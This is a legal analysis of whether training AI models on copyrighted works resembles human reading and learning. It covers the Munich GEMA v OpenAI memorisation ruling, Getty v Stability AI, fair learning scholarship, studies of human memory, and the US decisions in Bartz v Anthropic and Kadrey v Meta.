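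On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) ruled mostly for GEMA. According to the editors' headnotes to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) (roughly, "unlawful reproduction through memorisation"), a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original with what the model produces from a simple prompt. The judges did not try to find the lyrics in the model's weights. PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) reports that the lyrics were too long and complex for chance to explain the match.

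The legal reasoning is close to the American definition of 1976. German law gives authors the right to reproduce their works, and EU law requires that right to cover reproduction by any means and in any form. The judges held that a memorised text is physically fixed in the model and that people can perceive it indirectly, with technical help. They thought this was true even though the model holds the text only as probability values. According to a summary by the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, it was enough that the training texts were present in the model in reproducible form.

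In *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, Meese (2025) notes that the judges found reproduction both in the model and in the chatbot's answers. They accepted that the EU's exception for text and data mining allowed assembling training data, but not training the model. Wyczik thinks the ruling undermines the purpose of the exception and stretches "reproduction" much too far.

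Because short prompts produced the lyrics, the inference that the model had stored them looks sound on the facts, but it is limited to songs that many websites quote. The match was not perfect. GEMA also complained that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to their authors, a claim the judges dismissed. But copyright has never required a copy to be free of mistakes, so a printer who misspells a few words of a novel has still copied it.

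The damages were small, at €4,620.70 according to Bar and Bench's *Law and ChatGPT*. The orders to stop infringing and to disclose the extent of the infringement are more serious. The judges found that OpenAI was at least negligent, because it had known about the risk of memorisation since 2021 or earlier, and they refused its request for six months to comply.

OpenAI's appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the German music site laut.de. That day the same court ruled largely for GEMA in a second case, against the music generator Suno, over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". That judgment, LG München I (2026), forbids Suno to copy the songs in the United States to train a model, and it was not final either. An adviser to the EU's highest court has given an opinion on Google's Gemini, but Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot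 With EU Google Opinion* describes it as concerning infringing answers to users.

### Would either claimant have won in the other court?

The Munich court's reasoning about memorisation would not have helped Getty if it had brought its evidence there. To show that its photographs were in the model's weights, Getty would have needed simple prompts that reproduced them, and it had none. It might have done better in Munich with a separate claim about the copies made for training.

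If GEMA had sued in London, Mrs Justice Smith's reasoning would have supported it on the main point. She held that something intangible can be an infringing copy, and she asked whether Stable Diffusion's weights had ever contained a copy. The Munich judges found that OpenAI's weights did contain copies. GEMA would probably have lost on importation, though, because people use GPT-4 through OpenAI's own servers. Mrs Justice Smith held that customers who used Stable Diffusion through a service hosted abroad imported nothing, whereas people who downloaded the weights did import them.

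The outcomes are therefore compatible. The works, the evidence and the legal questions were all different, and both courts considered it important whether the model contained a copy. Their wording is in some tension, because an English judge could read the remark about patterns and features as describing all weights, and the Munich judges would reject that description. But Getty had agreed in the case before Mrs Justice Smith that the weights held none of its pictures. People who cite her judgment as a finding that models never contain copies are relying on that concession, which concerned only Getty's own photographs.

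Getty's appeal raises the question of whether a model can be an infringing copy even if it contains none of the works it was trained on. The Munich judges did not need to answer that. If Getty wins, English law will be stricter than the Munich ruling on memorisation, and could cover any model trained abroad on unlicensed works and downloaded in Britain, even if nobody could recover a single work from it. That seems too broad. A history book is not an infringing copy of its sources just because its author photocopied them without permission, although the photocopies are.

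### The singer who knows the song by heart

The judge in the Getty trial declined to rely on any of the several analogies the lawyers offered, but a comparison with human memory is awkward for the Munich ruling. A singer who knows "Atemlos" by heart would meet the test that the Munich judges applied to GPT-4, because she can produce the song word for word on request and chance cannot explain the match. GEMA may be able to charge for a public performance, but nobody thinks it could sue her for knowing the song.

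A copy has to be a material object. A brain is one too, so this requirement excludes a singer's memory of "Atemlos" only if the law does not treat people as objects. People can own, sell, lend and inherit a copy, but they cannot do these things to a singer. If her memory counted as a copy, the song's copyright owner would have a say over what she may know, which is a much greater intrusion than a say over what she may sell.

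This reason for exempting her does not depend on how her memory works. Even if neuroscientists discovered that brains and language models store songs in exactly the same way, the model would still be a file rather than a person, so OpenAI would not get the singer's exemption. People who defend AI by pointing to similarities between neural networks and brains usually do not address this point.

Reliability of recall is a weaker candidate for distinguishing models from people. Most people remember only the gist of most books, but many Muslims know the whole Quran by heart. It is about 77,000 words long in Arabic, roughly the length of the first Harry Potter novel in English, and their recall may well be better than Llama's. Reliability does separate the works a model has memorised from those it has not.

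Sale also fails to define a copy. A photocopied novel is a copy even if it stays in a drawer, and singing for money doesn't make the singer a copy of the song. Commercial use bears on damages and fair use. It also helps distinguish two ways of supplying a model. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and charges for answers is rather like a singer who charges for performances, and a copyright owner can sue over the answers. A company that releases the weights gives everyone the means to produce the work, which a singer cannot do with her memory.

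The best practical answer is therefore that weights can be duplicated exactly, by anyone who has the file, in the time it takes to download it. A singer, by contrast, has to teach a song to pass it on, and each pupil has to learn it. Mrs Justice Smith thought that downloads of Stable Diffusion in Britain might run into the millions. If those weights had contained one of Getty's photographs, each download would have made another copy of it, and copyright began as a right to prevent that kind of copying.

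Being easy to duplicate isn't part of the legal definition of a copy either, since a painter's canvas is a copy however hard it is to reproduce. But it is a good reason to apply the law's ordinary rule about objects to weights, while the singer's freedom explains why the law doesn't extend to her memory. The reason for applying the rule to weights is weaker if the model never leaves its developer's servers and has reliable filters on its output. A song memorised by such a model is still a copy, but the copyright owner loses little from it while those protections hold.

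None of this makes a model a copy of a work that nobody can extract from it. Anyone can download and duplicate the Mengert model, but new pictures in Mengert's general style would not show that it contains any of her illustrations. To show that, someone would have to extract one of the illustrations from it.

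## Is training a model the same as reading or looking?

A visitor to a gallery can study a painting without copying it, but a computer cannot process the painting until somebody makes a digital copy, and copyright owners base their claim against training on that copy. Defenders of AI reply that the copy is incidental to how computers work, and that a developer wants much the same thing from the painting as the visitor does and should be equally free to get it. This argument is the best version of the third premise because it doesn't depend on a resemblance between a neural network and a brain.

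### The copy as a technicality

Copyright does not protect the ideas, facts and methods in a book. A person can learn them just by reading, but a machine-learning system has to copy the whole book, including its protected expression. Lemley and Casey (2021), in *Fair Learning*, worry that if this copy infringes, the owner of the expression will also control the ideas, at least against anyone who uses a computer. They want judges to presume that a developer's purpose is fair when it copies works to get at their unprotected parts. Brauneis, who rejects the argument, calls its goal "perceptual parity" between people and machines.

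Lemley and Casey's standard example is a company that trains a computer to recognise stop signs. It wants photographs for the signs in them, and doesn't care how the photographers lit or composed their pictures. Lemley and Casey also argue that a training set may contain millions of works with thousands of owners, so nobody could license them all, and a right to refuse would stop the training without getting the authors paid. This argument was more convincing in 2021 than it is now. Brauneis describes Stable Audio, a music generator that Stability AI trained entirely on tracks from one licensing platform. About 10 per cent of the platform's musicians opted out at first, and the rest receive some payment. It is still hard to see how anyone would license pictures scattered across the web.

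*Fair Learning* makes one large reservation. A developer who trains a system to write songs in the style of Ariana Grande is after her expression, and Lemley and Casey think the fair use question then "can—and should—become much tougher". They don't conclude that such training is always unfair, since a person may learn what makes an Ariana Grande song sound the way it does. They worry about a system whose songs compete with hers. In 2021 they could treat such systems as exceptions, but most of the present argument is about them. The reservation clearly covers the Mengert model, because its maker chose Mengert's illustrations to get her look.

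### Copies that nobody enjoys

Sag (2023) argued in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that training is usually a "non-expressive use", his term for copying that does not deliver a work's expression to anyone. American courts have accepted several such uses as fair, including search engines and plagiarism detectors. Sag compared a language model to a student who learns from books rather than a monk who copies them. He admitted in a footnote that the comparison is imperfect, because a student can ask questions and a model only adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors.

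Sag's concession about memorisation matters more. If ordinary and foreseeable uses of a model produce infringing text, he thinks the non-expressive rationale no longer applies, and he sees no obvious replacement outside non-commercial research. In 2023 he called memorisation very rare. After the Harry Potter results, a developer that relies on his argument would have to show that ordinary users cannot extract such a book from its model.

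The leading precedent is *Sega v. Accolade*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 1992. Accolade wanted to sell its own games for Sega's console, so it copied the code of Sega's games and took it apart to learn how a cartridge communicates with the console. The court rejected Accolade's broadest claim, that copying at an intermediate stage never infringes unless the final product resembles the original. It held that the copying was fair use because Accolade needed it to reach functional information that copyright doesn't protect. Accolade's need was narrower than that of most AI developers, because a technical manual containing none of Sega's creative work would have met it.

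Bracha argues in *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production* (2024) that the judges reached the right result for the wrong reason. In his view, they assumed that any physical copy matters to copyright and then looked for a way to excuse it. He calls this the physicalist fallacy because it treats a physical event as important in itself, when copyright concerns expression, and expression has value only when somebody experiences it. He imagines a lander that prints a poem on the dark side of a moon, where nobody will ever see it. The printout is technically a reproduction, but he thinks it is no more relevant to copyright than using a book as a doorstop. He thinks the same of training files, which exist for a machine to process and which nobody will read.

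Bracha distinguishes training files from a bootlegger's unsold discs, which nobody has enjoyed either. The bootlegger made the discs for people to enjoy, and the law forbids making them because copyright owners could hardly ever prove that a customer had watched a particular disc. Training files are never meant for anyone's enjoyment, so this reason for forbidding copies doesn't cover them.

Bracha accepts that training files may fit the statutory definition of a copy, but denies that this is enough for infringement. For example, a later work must also be substantially similar to the earlier one, a test that judges developed without any statutory wording to base it on. Bracha also has a practical motive. Defendants have to prove fair use, which is expensive and unpredictable, so the defence mostly helps companies that can afford lawyers.

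He is right that judges have always added limits to copyright. But nobody gains anything from the poem on the moon, whereas a developer gains a commercial product from its training files, partly because of how their authors wrote. Bracha would say the developer gains knowledge of how to write, which copyright has never covered. The moon example doesn't help settle the real disagreement, which is whether that knowledge excuses the copying.

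Bracha falls back on the merger doctrine, which lets people copy expression when they cannot use an idea without it. The doctrine seems a poor fit because a developer needs a great many novels to teach a model how novels work, but doesn't need any particular one, and could use novels that are out of copyright or whose owners agree. *Baker v. Selden* let readers use Selden's accounting method, but they still had to obtain his book lawfully.

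The legal theorist Abraham Drassinower reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He treats a work as an author's communication with the public, so an infringer wrongs the author by making her speak when she hasn't chosen to. On this view, a copy that communicates nothing to anyone doesn't use the work as a work. This explains well why nobody should be liable for the copies a computer makes automatically as it runs. It is harder to apply to a library of pirated novels that a company deliberately collected because of how well they communicate.

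### Copies that last a second

American law already ignores some copies because they are transitory, not because no one reads them. Two appeals court decisions show how unclear it is when a copy counts as transitory.

*MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* (1993), the decision that alarmed Litman, concerned an operating system that loaded into memory when a repair company's technicians switched on customers' computers. The Ninth Circuit thought the software in memory was stable enough to count as a copy, since a technician could use it to read the machine's error log. Congress exempted repair companies in 1998 but did not overturn the general rule that loading software into memory makes a copy.

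The Second Circuit took a narrower view of what counts as a copy in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). A cable company had designed a video recorder that kept customers' recordings on the company's own equipment. Every programme passed through a buffer that held no more than 1.2 seconds of it at a time, which the judges decided was too short for the fragments to count as copies. They read *MAI* as holding that loading a program into memory can make a copy, not that it always does.

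Developers normally keep training files far longer than that. According to Lemley and Casey, developers need a lasting collection for testing successive versions of a system. But Bracha mentions Benjamin Sobel's suggestion that technical progress may remove the need to store training data. Suppose a robot walked round a museum with a camera, adjusted a model's weights in response to each frame, and erased the frame within a second. Under *Cartoon Network*, the robot's owner would probably have made no copies of the paintings in training. The painters could still sue over the model's output, or over the weights if someone could recover a painting from them, but they would have lost their claim about training.

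That model might take as much paid work from living painters as one trained on stored files. A rule based on how long a file lasts therefore protects painters from competition only by chance, which supports the view that the copy is a technicality. But this argument doesn't help a developer who did store the files, just as being free to read a library novel doesn't excuse photocopying it.

Brauneis adds that training involves many more temporary copies than people realise. The first layer of one well-known image network makes sixty-four filtered versions of each picture. He also mistakenly counts about fifty progressively noisier versions of every training image, more than half still recognisable. That figure comes from a paper about how many steps a finished model needs to generate a good picture. In training, each use of an image makes one noisy version, so the number depends on how often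 the program goes through the collection. Brauneis concedes that all these copies may be too brief to count in law.

### Three meanings of "expression"

Brauneis's more important reply to the idea of non-expressive use is that it persuades people partly because its defenders switch between three meanings of "expression".

The first is what he calls constitutive expression, the individual creative choices in a work. George Saunders's story *Fox 8* has a fox for a narrator, and its misspellings, such as "Chiken" and "Super Fare Deel", are choices of this kind. A use is non-expressive in this sense if the user is indifferent to those choices, as Accolade was. Developers of image generators do care about them. OpenAI has illustrated training with pictures of cups, from which a model supposedly learns only what cups have in common. Brauneis searched for "cup" in LAION-5B, the collection from which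 Stability AI drew its training images. He found an Impressionist oil painting by Diane Leonard and a surrealist sketch by Jacek Yerka of a castle in a teacup, both with the artist's name in the caption. Other captions in such collections contain words like "baroque", "cubist" and "muted". Developers keep these pictures and captions because they want customers to be able to use such names and words in their requests.

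Bracha answers that a model extracts patterns common to many works, and that these patterns are a kind of social information no single author owns. Brauneis accepts the description but thinks it fits people equally well. Readers also remember techniques, moods and broad outlines, and they remember them better after meeting them in many books. This similarity gives developers no greater right to copy than a reader has.

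Brauneis's second meaning is actionable expression, a combination of choices complex enough that copying it would infringe. In *Nichols v. Universal* (1930), Judge Learned Hand held that a film company did not infringe the play *Abie's Irish Rose* by taking a secret romance between a Jewish and an Irish Catholic character, their marriage, and fathers who quarrel and make up. Training is non-expressive in this second sense as long as the model's output isn't substantially similar to any training work. The same is true of most human learning, so judges who excused developers on this ground would also have to excuse a reader who photocopies a library novel for inspiration.

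The third meaning, felt expression, is the pleasure or other reaction of someone who experiences the work. Machines differ from people here, since as far as anyone knows a computer has no such reactions. Brauneis thinks this difference should not count. People learn from every work they enjoy, and Congress called the first federal copyright statute, in 1790, an act "for the encouragement of learning". He also thinks the judges in *Baker v. Selden* were wrong to treat pleasure as the final purpose of pictures, since art students learn perspective from paintings as well as from textbooks. If authors create works partly for people to learn from, a developer who uses them for learning is not using them for a wholly new purpose.

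To test the third meaning, Brauneis imagines an employer who drugs its workers so that they feel no pleasure, then has them read copyrighted books and write stories to order. If a lack of enjoyment excused copying, the employer could copy every book in the world for them without paying. The example is a good objection to any argument that relies on pleasure alone. It doesn't quite refute Sag, who has defined a non-expressive use as one not intended to let people enjoy, appreciate or comprehend the expression, because the drugged workers would still comprehend the books.

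Brauneis is still right that exempting machine training from copyright because machines feel nothing when they read would make it cheaper to train a machine than to educate a person for the same job.

### How well people remember

Even if training is an expressive use, perhaps people's freedom to read and look should extend to it. Brauneis replies that this freedom depends on the weakness of human memory.

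American copyright law regulates making and selling copies more strictly than performing and displaying works. It leaves private performances alone and exempts a long list of public ones. Brauneis explains this by what people can do afterwards, since someone who has watched a film once has not acquired it. He suggests that if everyone could recall any page or painting they had seen almost perfectly, showing someone a novel would be as good as giving her a copy, and Congress might not have left private showings free. Streaming is a real example. A listener who can summon any song hardly needs to buy it, so a service that plays songs on request needs individual licences from the owners of recordings, while one that works more like radio can use a standard licence.

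This explains well why the law is the way it is. Whether it excludes machines depends on how well people and models actually retain works.

*Remembering* (1932), by the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett, reports the classic study of how people remember stories. Bartlett had English volunteers read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale, and write it out from memory after fifteen minutes and again at much longer intervals. Their versions became shorter and more English. Canoes became boats, seal hunting became fishing, and the ghosts tended to disappear. Bartlett concluded that people remember a story by rebuilding it from an outline and their own expectations, rather than by looking up a stored text.

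People forget exact wording quickly. In 1967 Jacqueline Sachs played recorded passages to volunteers and asked whether a test sentence was identical to one they had heard. When she asked immediately, they noticed most changes. After another eighty syllables, which took less than half a minute, they still usually noticed changes in meaning but could barely detect changes that preserved it. Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna later theorized that people store the gist of an experience separately from its exact details and usually lose the details sooner. This distinction fits copyright fairly well, because copyright usually protects wording but often doesn't protect gist. The fit isn't exact, since a detailed plot can be protected expression and a reader may remember it for years.

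Memory for pictures is much better. Lionel Standing reported in 1973 that he had shown volunteers 10,000 pictures over five days, for five seconds each. Two days later he showed them pairs, each containing one old picture and one new one, and they picked the old one 83 per cent of the time. A person who remembered nothing would get half the pairs right by guessing. If p is the share of pictures the volunteers remembered, and they guessed at the rest, then

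p + (1 − p)/2 = 0.83

which makes p 0.66, or about 6,600 pictures.

People can retain a good deal of detail from the pictures they see, so the claim that they keep only vague impressions is too strong. In 2008, Timothy Brady, Talia Konkle, George Alvarez and Aude Oliva showed volunteers pictures of 2,500 objects for three seconds each over five and a half hours. When asked to pick the picture they had seen over a new one, the volunteers chose correctly 92 per cent of the time if the new picture showed a different kind of object, 88 per cent if it showed another object of the same kind, and 87 per cent if it showed the same object in a different state or position.

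But recognising a picture is much easier than reproducing it. A volunteer who could pick the right teapot out of two probably couldn't have drawn it accurately, and copyright mainly concerns reproduction. A model that has memorised a photograph can produce a near-copy for anyone who finds the right prompt. Human memory for music is closer to a model's memorisation, because people often remember a melody note for note. Brauneis suggests this is why all the significant cases on unconscious copying concern songs.

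The comparison also depends on which works one considers. The Copyright Alliance's *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd* quotes the novelist David Baldacci's testimony that he could not remember every line of John Irving's novels and that AI could. Measurements of what models retain don't support his claim about AI for most books. Brauneis concedes that human memory and a model may not be very different here, since both mostly keep patterns. His perfect-recall argument is therefore strong for famous works that a model can recite but weak for the much larger number that it cannot.

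### Seventy-six thousand years of reading

Brauneis relies more on scale. OpenAI apparently trained GPT-4 in about three months on 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 10 trillion words, though his source for this is a post on Twitter. At 250 words a minute, a person would need

10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 250 = 40,000,000,000 minutes

which is about 76,000 years of reading day and night. Many people could share the work. A million of them could finish in four weeks, but none would know more than a tiny part of it, and they would need a great many books. Brauneis thinks the important thing is that a training program analyses every text in exactly the same way and combines the results in one model, which people could not do without making copies.

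The sum is right, and it would be about as impressive if the Twitter figure were ten times too high. But it doesn't quite prove Brauneis's point that training exceeds what people can do without copies, because even a person who owned a copy of every book ever printed couldn't read 10 trillion words. Scale is also not part of the test for infringement. Someone who reads a thousand novels doesn't need permission any more than someone who reads one. The sum does show that legislators who left reading unrestricted had no reason to think about reading on this scale, so nobody can treat their silence as approval.

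### What audiences give back

Authors let people read and look for free partly because of what those people may do next. In Brauneis's account, a musician posts a song hoping that listeners will buy a concert ticket, and a writer publishes an opinion hoping to change minds. Others want readers to see the advertisements on their pages, or just want people to like their work. All of this requires an audience that can feel something, remember it and act on it, which a training program does not provide.

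Ed Newton-Rex, a former Stability AI executive whom the Copyright Alliance quotes, describes learning from published work as a social contract. He says authors have always accepted, when they publish, that other people will learn from their work, but they never agreed to compete with machines that had learned from it.

American courts have not always protected authors' reasons for publishing. Brauneis discusses a 2014 decision in which the Ninth Circuit let a satellite company help customers skip the advertisements in programmes they had recorded. He replies that those viewers still saw the programmes and could still become fans of their makers. That is true, but the law doesn't require anyone to become a fan. A person who borrows a novel, hates it and tells nobody about it has given the author very little, yet she was as free to read it as anyone else. The argument is a better account of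 why authors tolerate free reading in general than of what any particular reader owes. It is also more persuasive for pictures that artists post online for publicity than for books that developers could simply have bought.

### Whether machines would get more freedom than people

In *Unfair Learning*, Atkinson (2026) uses the comparison between AI and people to argue against the developers. He argues that the legal arguments for letting AI companies copy, and eight further ones, all apply to people at least as well. His summary, the University of Akron's *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can’t You?*, gives examples. People, like AI, extract ideas from what they read, and they are less likely than AI to repeat a paragraph word for word by accident. They also do less harm to the market, because nobody can write hundreds of novels a minute. If these arguments excuse a company that copies a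 library, they should also excuse a student who does the same, and then hardly anyone would have to pay for a book. *Unsettled Law* (2024) makes a similar point about science: people have produced profound new theories, and would probably produce more if they could read everything without fear of being sued.

This is a strong reply to anyone who says that machines should be free to copy because people are free to learn, though "every one" is an exaggeration. A student who copies a novel reads it, so her copy replaces one she might have bought to enjoy, which isn't true of a training file. She also doesn't have to find and pay millions of owners. Lemley and Casey accept part of Atkinson's conclusion, because they want fair learning to cover people too. They would reconsider a case that Texaco lost after its scientists photocopied journal articles, since the scientists wanted the data, not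 the prose. But they don't claim that a person may copy anything as long as she learns from it, which is roughly the freedom that developers want.

Other critics deny that training is like reading or looking. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) says that "humans read; AI systems copy." Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, argued in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* (2024) that developers call works "data" to hide that they are exploiting expression. Her argument describes well how image generators use artists' names. The claim that humans read and AI systems copy is also true, but Lemley, Casey and Bracha already accept that machines copy. They ask why it should matter when nobody reads the copy.

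The copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, whom the Copyright Alliance also quotes, says that nobody would call an art student an infringer for making private sketches of Velázquez's *Las Meninas*, but that AI systems copy on a massive scale. (Velázquez died in 1660, so anyone may copy the painting, but the example would work as well with a living artist.) She is probably right about how people would react. But if a student's private study copies are harmless, copying can't be the whole objection to training, and critics have to explain why the scale matters.

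### The word "learn"

Some of this dispute comes from vocabulary. Smit (2026), in *Metaphors we judge (AI) by*, argues that people so consistently describe generative AI as a brain, with neurons that learn and memorise, that lawyers stop noticing the metaphor. They then reason that learning is free and training is learning, so training is free. Smit considers the claim that training is learning false if taken literally. People also describe human memory as computer storage, as if one could open a PDF file in one's head. Bartlett's volunteers show how misleading this comparison is.

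Smit describes an argument he calls the "reverse reductio", which one federal judge has used. Someone making this argument describes training as learning, then warns that if developers must pay for training, schoolchildren will have to pay for learning to write. The argument assumes that the two activities are the same, which is the point in dispute.

Smit's warning is useful, but it doesn't show that training is unlike learning. Smit openly assumes that machines "learn" only metaphorically, and acknowledges that people with a different view of the mind will disagree. Even a metaphor can pick out a real similarity. Both students and models do better on new examples after seeing old ones, and that improvement is what developers are trying to achieve. Critics also use loaded words, such as "ingests" and "scrapes", which make a company's use of novels sound bad before anyone has explained what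 is wrong with it.

A safer method is to describe what happened without either vocabulary. Somebody downloaded a file, a program used it to adjust some numbers, and the resulting model can or cannot reproduce the work. We can then ask the legal question about each of these facts separately.

### Which likeness matters

Training could resemble reading in how it works, what it leaves behind, or how it affects other people, and these similarities matter to the law for different reasons.

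Whether training works the way human learning does matters least, because even a perfect match between brains and training programs would not change who had copied the books. How training works is relevant where it involves making copies, or where a developer's choices make copying in the output more likely. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) proposes judging a model by how its developers trained it as well as by whether its outputs resemble the training data. Such a test could consider, for example, whether the developers repeated the same picture many times in the training set.

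What the model retains from training matters more, because it helps determine whether the weights are a copy and whether Sag's defence is available. In this respect training often resembles reading, since a model that has kept only general patterns from a novel retains roughly what an attentive reader might. The resemblance is much weaker when the model can reproduce the novel word for word.

Neither kind of likeness puts a developer in the same legal position as a reader. Unless judges adopt Bracha's view, a developer who stores the files needs a fair use defence, while a reader needs none. The comparison with reading can support that defence, particularly when the developer bought its copies and the model reproduces none of them, but it cannot replace it. The third premise is therefore too simple.

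Fair use also depends on market effects. A person who spends years learning to draw like Hollie Mengert can take on only so many commissions, while anyone who downloads the Mengert model can produce as many pictures with her general look as they like. If the law counts only sales lost to infringing copies, this difference may not matter, because the pictures need not infringe in either case. If it also counts sales lost to lawful pictures in a similar style, the difference could matter more than how machines learn.

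## What have American courts made of the comparison with human learning?

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled, two days apart, on whether companies may train language models on books without permission. Judge William Alsup compared a model to a person who reads in order to write. Judge Vince Chhabria called one version of that comparison "inapt". Both thought training was highly transformative, and neither case involved a chatbot that reproduced whole books for users. They disagreed mainly about which lost sales matter to fair use, and older decisions offer some support for each position.

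### Copying for another purpose

When the Ninth Circuit excused Accolade's copying of Sega's games in 1992, it was not much troubled that Accolade's own games competed with Sega's. The judges thought that a customer might easily buy games from both companies, and that more independently written games were the kind of growth in creative work that copyright is supposed to encourage. AI developers can use this part of *Sega v. Accolade* to argue that competition from new, lawful works is no reason to forbid the copying that made those works possible. But the new works in that case were only a few games, written by people.

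In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit let Google scan more than 20 million books without permission to build a search engine. Users could search the full text but saw only snippets, each about an eighth of a page, and Google kept parts of every book out of view so that nobody could piece together a substitute. The judges held that helping people find books is a very different purpose from giving them books to read.

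They admitted that some authors would lose sales because of snippets. In their example, a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio finds the year in a snippet from a biography and no longer needs the book. The biographer loses a reader only because the student found a fact. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so such a loss generally doesn't count against the copier.

The Supreme Court made fair use harder to establish in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981, and in 1984 she licensed the photograph to *Vanity Fair* for $400, for one-time use as a reference for an illustration. The illustrator, Andy Warhol, made fifteen more works from it without telling her. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put one of these on a cover, and Goldsmith got nothing. The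 foundation argued that Warhol had transformed the photograph by giving it a new meaning. The Court held that the first fair use factor favoured Goldsmith anyway, because both pictures were licensed to magazines to illustrate stories about Prince.

After *Warhol*, judges ask how far the copier's purpose differs from the original's and weigh that difference against the commercial nature of the use. New meaning or a famous artist's style is not enough by itself to excuse the copying. For AI, the result depends largely on how broadly a judge describes the purpose of training. That purpose is nothing like a novelist's if the judge describes it as adjusting a model's weights, but much the same if the judge describes it as producing stories for people to read.

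### Readers and pirated books

Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept all these files in a central library and trained models on selections from them.

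In his order of 23 June 2025 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that the training was fair use. He assumed, as the authors contended, that the models retained compressed copies of the books. But the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given users infringing text, and Anthropic had added filters to prevent it.

The comparison with human learning was central to Judge Alsup's reasoning. He observed that everyone reads texts and then writes new ones. Readers may have to pay to get a book, but he thought it "unthinkable" to charge them each time they read it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing. He noted that readers have always absorbed the themes of books and the ways writers solve problems of style. In his view, Anthropic's models had likewise learned from the books in order to write something different.

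This argument is more careful than the slogan that learning is free, because it takes into account that people usually pay for access. But the judge used it to excuse copying, which people don't need to do when they read. Smit calls this reasoning a "reverse reductio".

The authors complained that Claude would produce many books that compete with theirs. Judge Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching children to write well leads to an explosion of competing works. He did not think the Copyright Act was concerned with that kind of competition.

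Judge Alsup treated the pirated books much more strictly (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Anthropic argued that it had downloaded them for a lawful purpose, training. The judge answered that it had also kept them as a permanent library, including books it decided not to train on. He doubted that any company could show it needed to pirate a book it could have bought. He found it fair to scan the purchased books, because each digital file replaced a printed copy that Anthropic had paid for and destroyed.

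Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, gives July 2026 as the date of approval and calls the sum a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. Calling it a benchmark is misleading, because the judge had already ruled that the training was fair use and the claims left for trial were about the pirated library. Those claims were dangerous to Anthropic because a jury may award up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, and the company had copied a great many. The settlement also ended the case before an appeals court could review the comparison with human readers.

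### The flood of competing books

The US District Court for the Northern District of California issued the other ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, on 25 June 2025. Thirteen authors, most of them famous novelists, sued Meta for downloading their books and using them to train its Llama models.

Meta first tried to buy licences, and the head of its generative AI work discussed spending up to $100 million. It found that individual authors, rather than publishers, mostly held the right to license books for training, and that no organisation sold such licences collectively. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, some publishers apparently ignored Meta, and only one named a price. In spring 2023, after the matter was escalated to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on books from Library Genesis, a large pirate site. It gave up on licensing after confirming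 that the site had most of the works several publishers could have licensed to it.

Judge Chhabria accepted that training Llama was transformative, but thought market harm mattered more. He wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He expected such products to reduce sales of the books they were trained on, and so weaken people's incentive to write. Under this theory, known as market dilution, the competing works need not copy anything.

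He thought the effect would vary with the type of book. Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* would probably keep its readers, because it is near the top of so many people's lists, but less famous biographies of Lyndon Johnson would suffer. Romances and spy novels were more vulnerable than *The Catcher in the Rye*, and he was unsure about memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. If he is right, dilution mostly harms authors whose books are obscure, because readers can replace those books most easily. These authors also have the least to gain from evidence of memorisation, since models tend to memorise famous books.

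Meta won anyway. The authors had relied on two other kinds of harm, and Judge Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers". They argued first that Llama could reproduce their text, but Meta's expert could not get it to produce more than about fifty words of any of their books, which is consistent with how little of *Sandman Slim* Cooper and colleagues recovered. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. The judge thought this circular, because an author loses a fee only if the law requires the developer to pay one, and that was the question he had to decide.

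Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta without a trial because the authors had offered no evidence and hardly any argument on dilution. He stressed that the decision bound only these thirteen authors and did not make Meta's training lawful in general. He predicted that in most cases training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal. That prediction has attracted a lot of attention, but it was not necessary to the result, and neither his views nor Judge Alsup's bind other trial judges.

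### Which lost sales count

Both judges accepted that a model trained on books can produce a great many new texts that infringe no copyright. Judge Alsup reasoned that these texts harm authors in the same way as other people's lawful books, by taking sales, and that copyright has never protected authors from such competition. On his view, it doesn't matter whether a child or a model learned to write the new books, or how many there are. Judge Chhabria considered how much harm the texts do and how that would affect people deciding whether to write. On his view, schoolchildren are a poor comparison, because each one takes years to teach and most never publish anything.

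The precedents give Judge Alsup some support. Accolade's new games and the student's fact about Roosevelt both cost somebody sales, and the courts did not count those losses against the copier. In a 1994 case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court also said that a parody which kills demand for a song by mocking it does no harm that copyright law recognises. So an author has to show more than that copying led to fewer sales.

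The wording of the statute supports Judge Chhabria. The fourth factor is the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, and Congress did not say that the effect must come through infringing copies. The older cases also involved far less competition. I don't expect a rule that made sense for a few video games to automatically make sense for a machine that writes novels in minutes.

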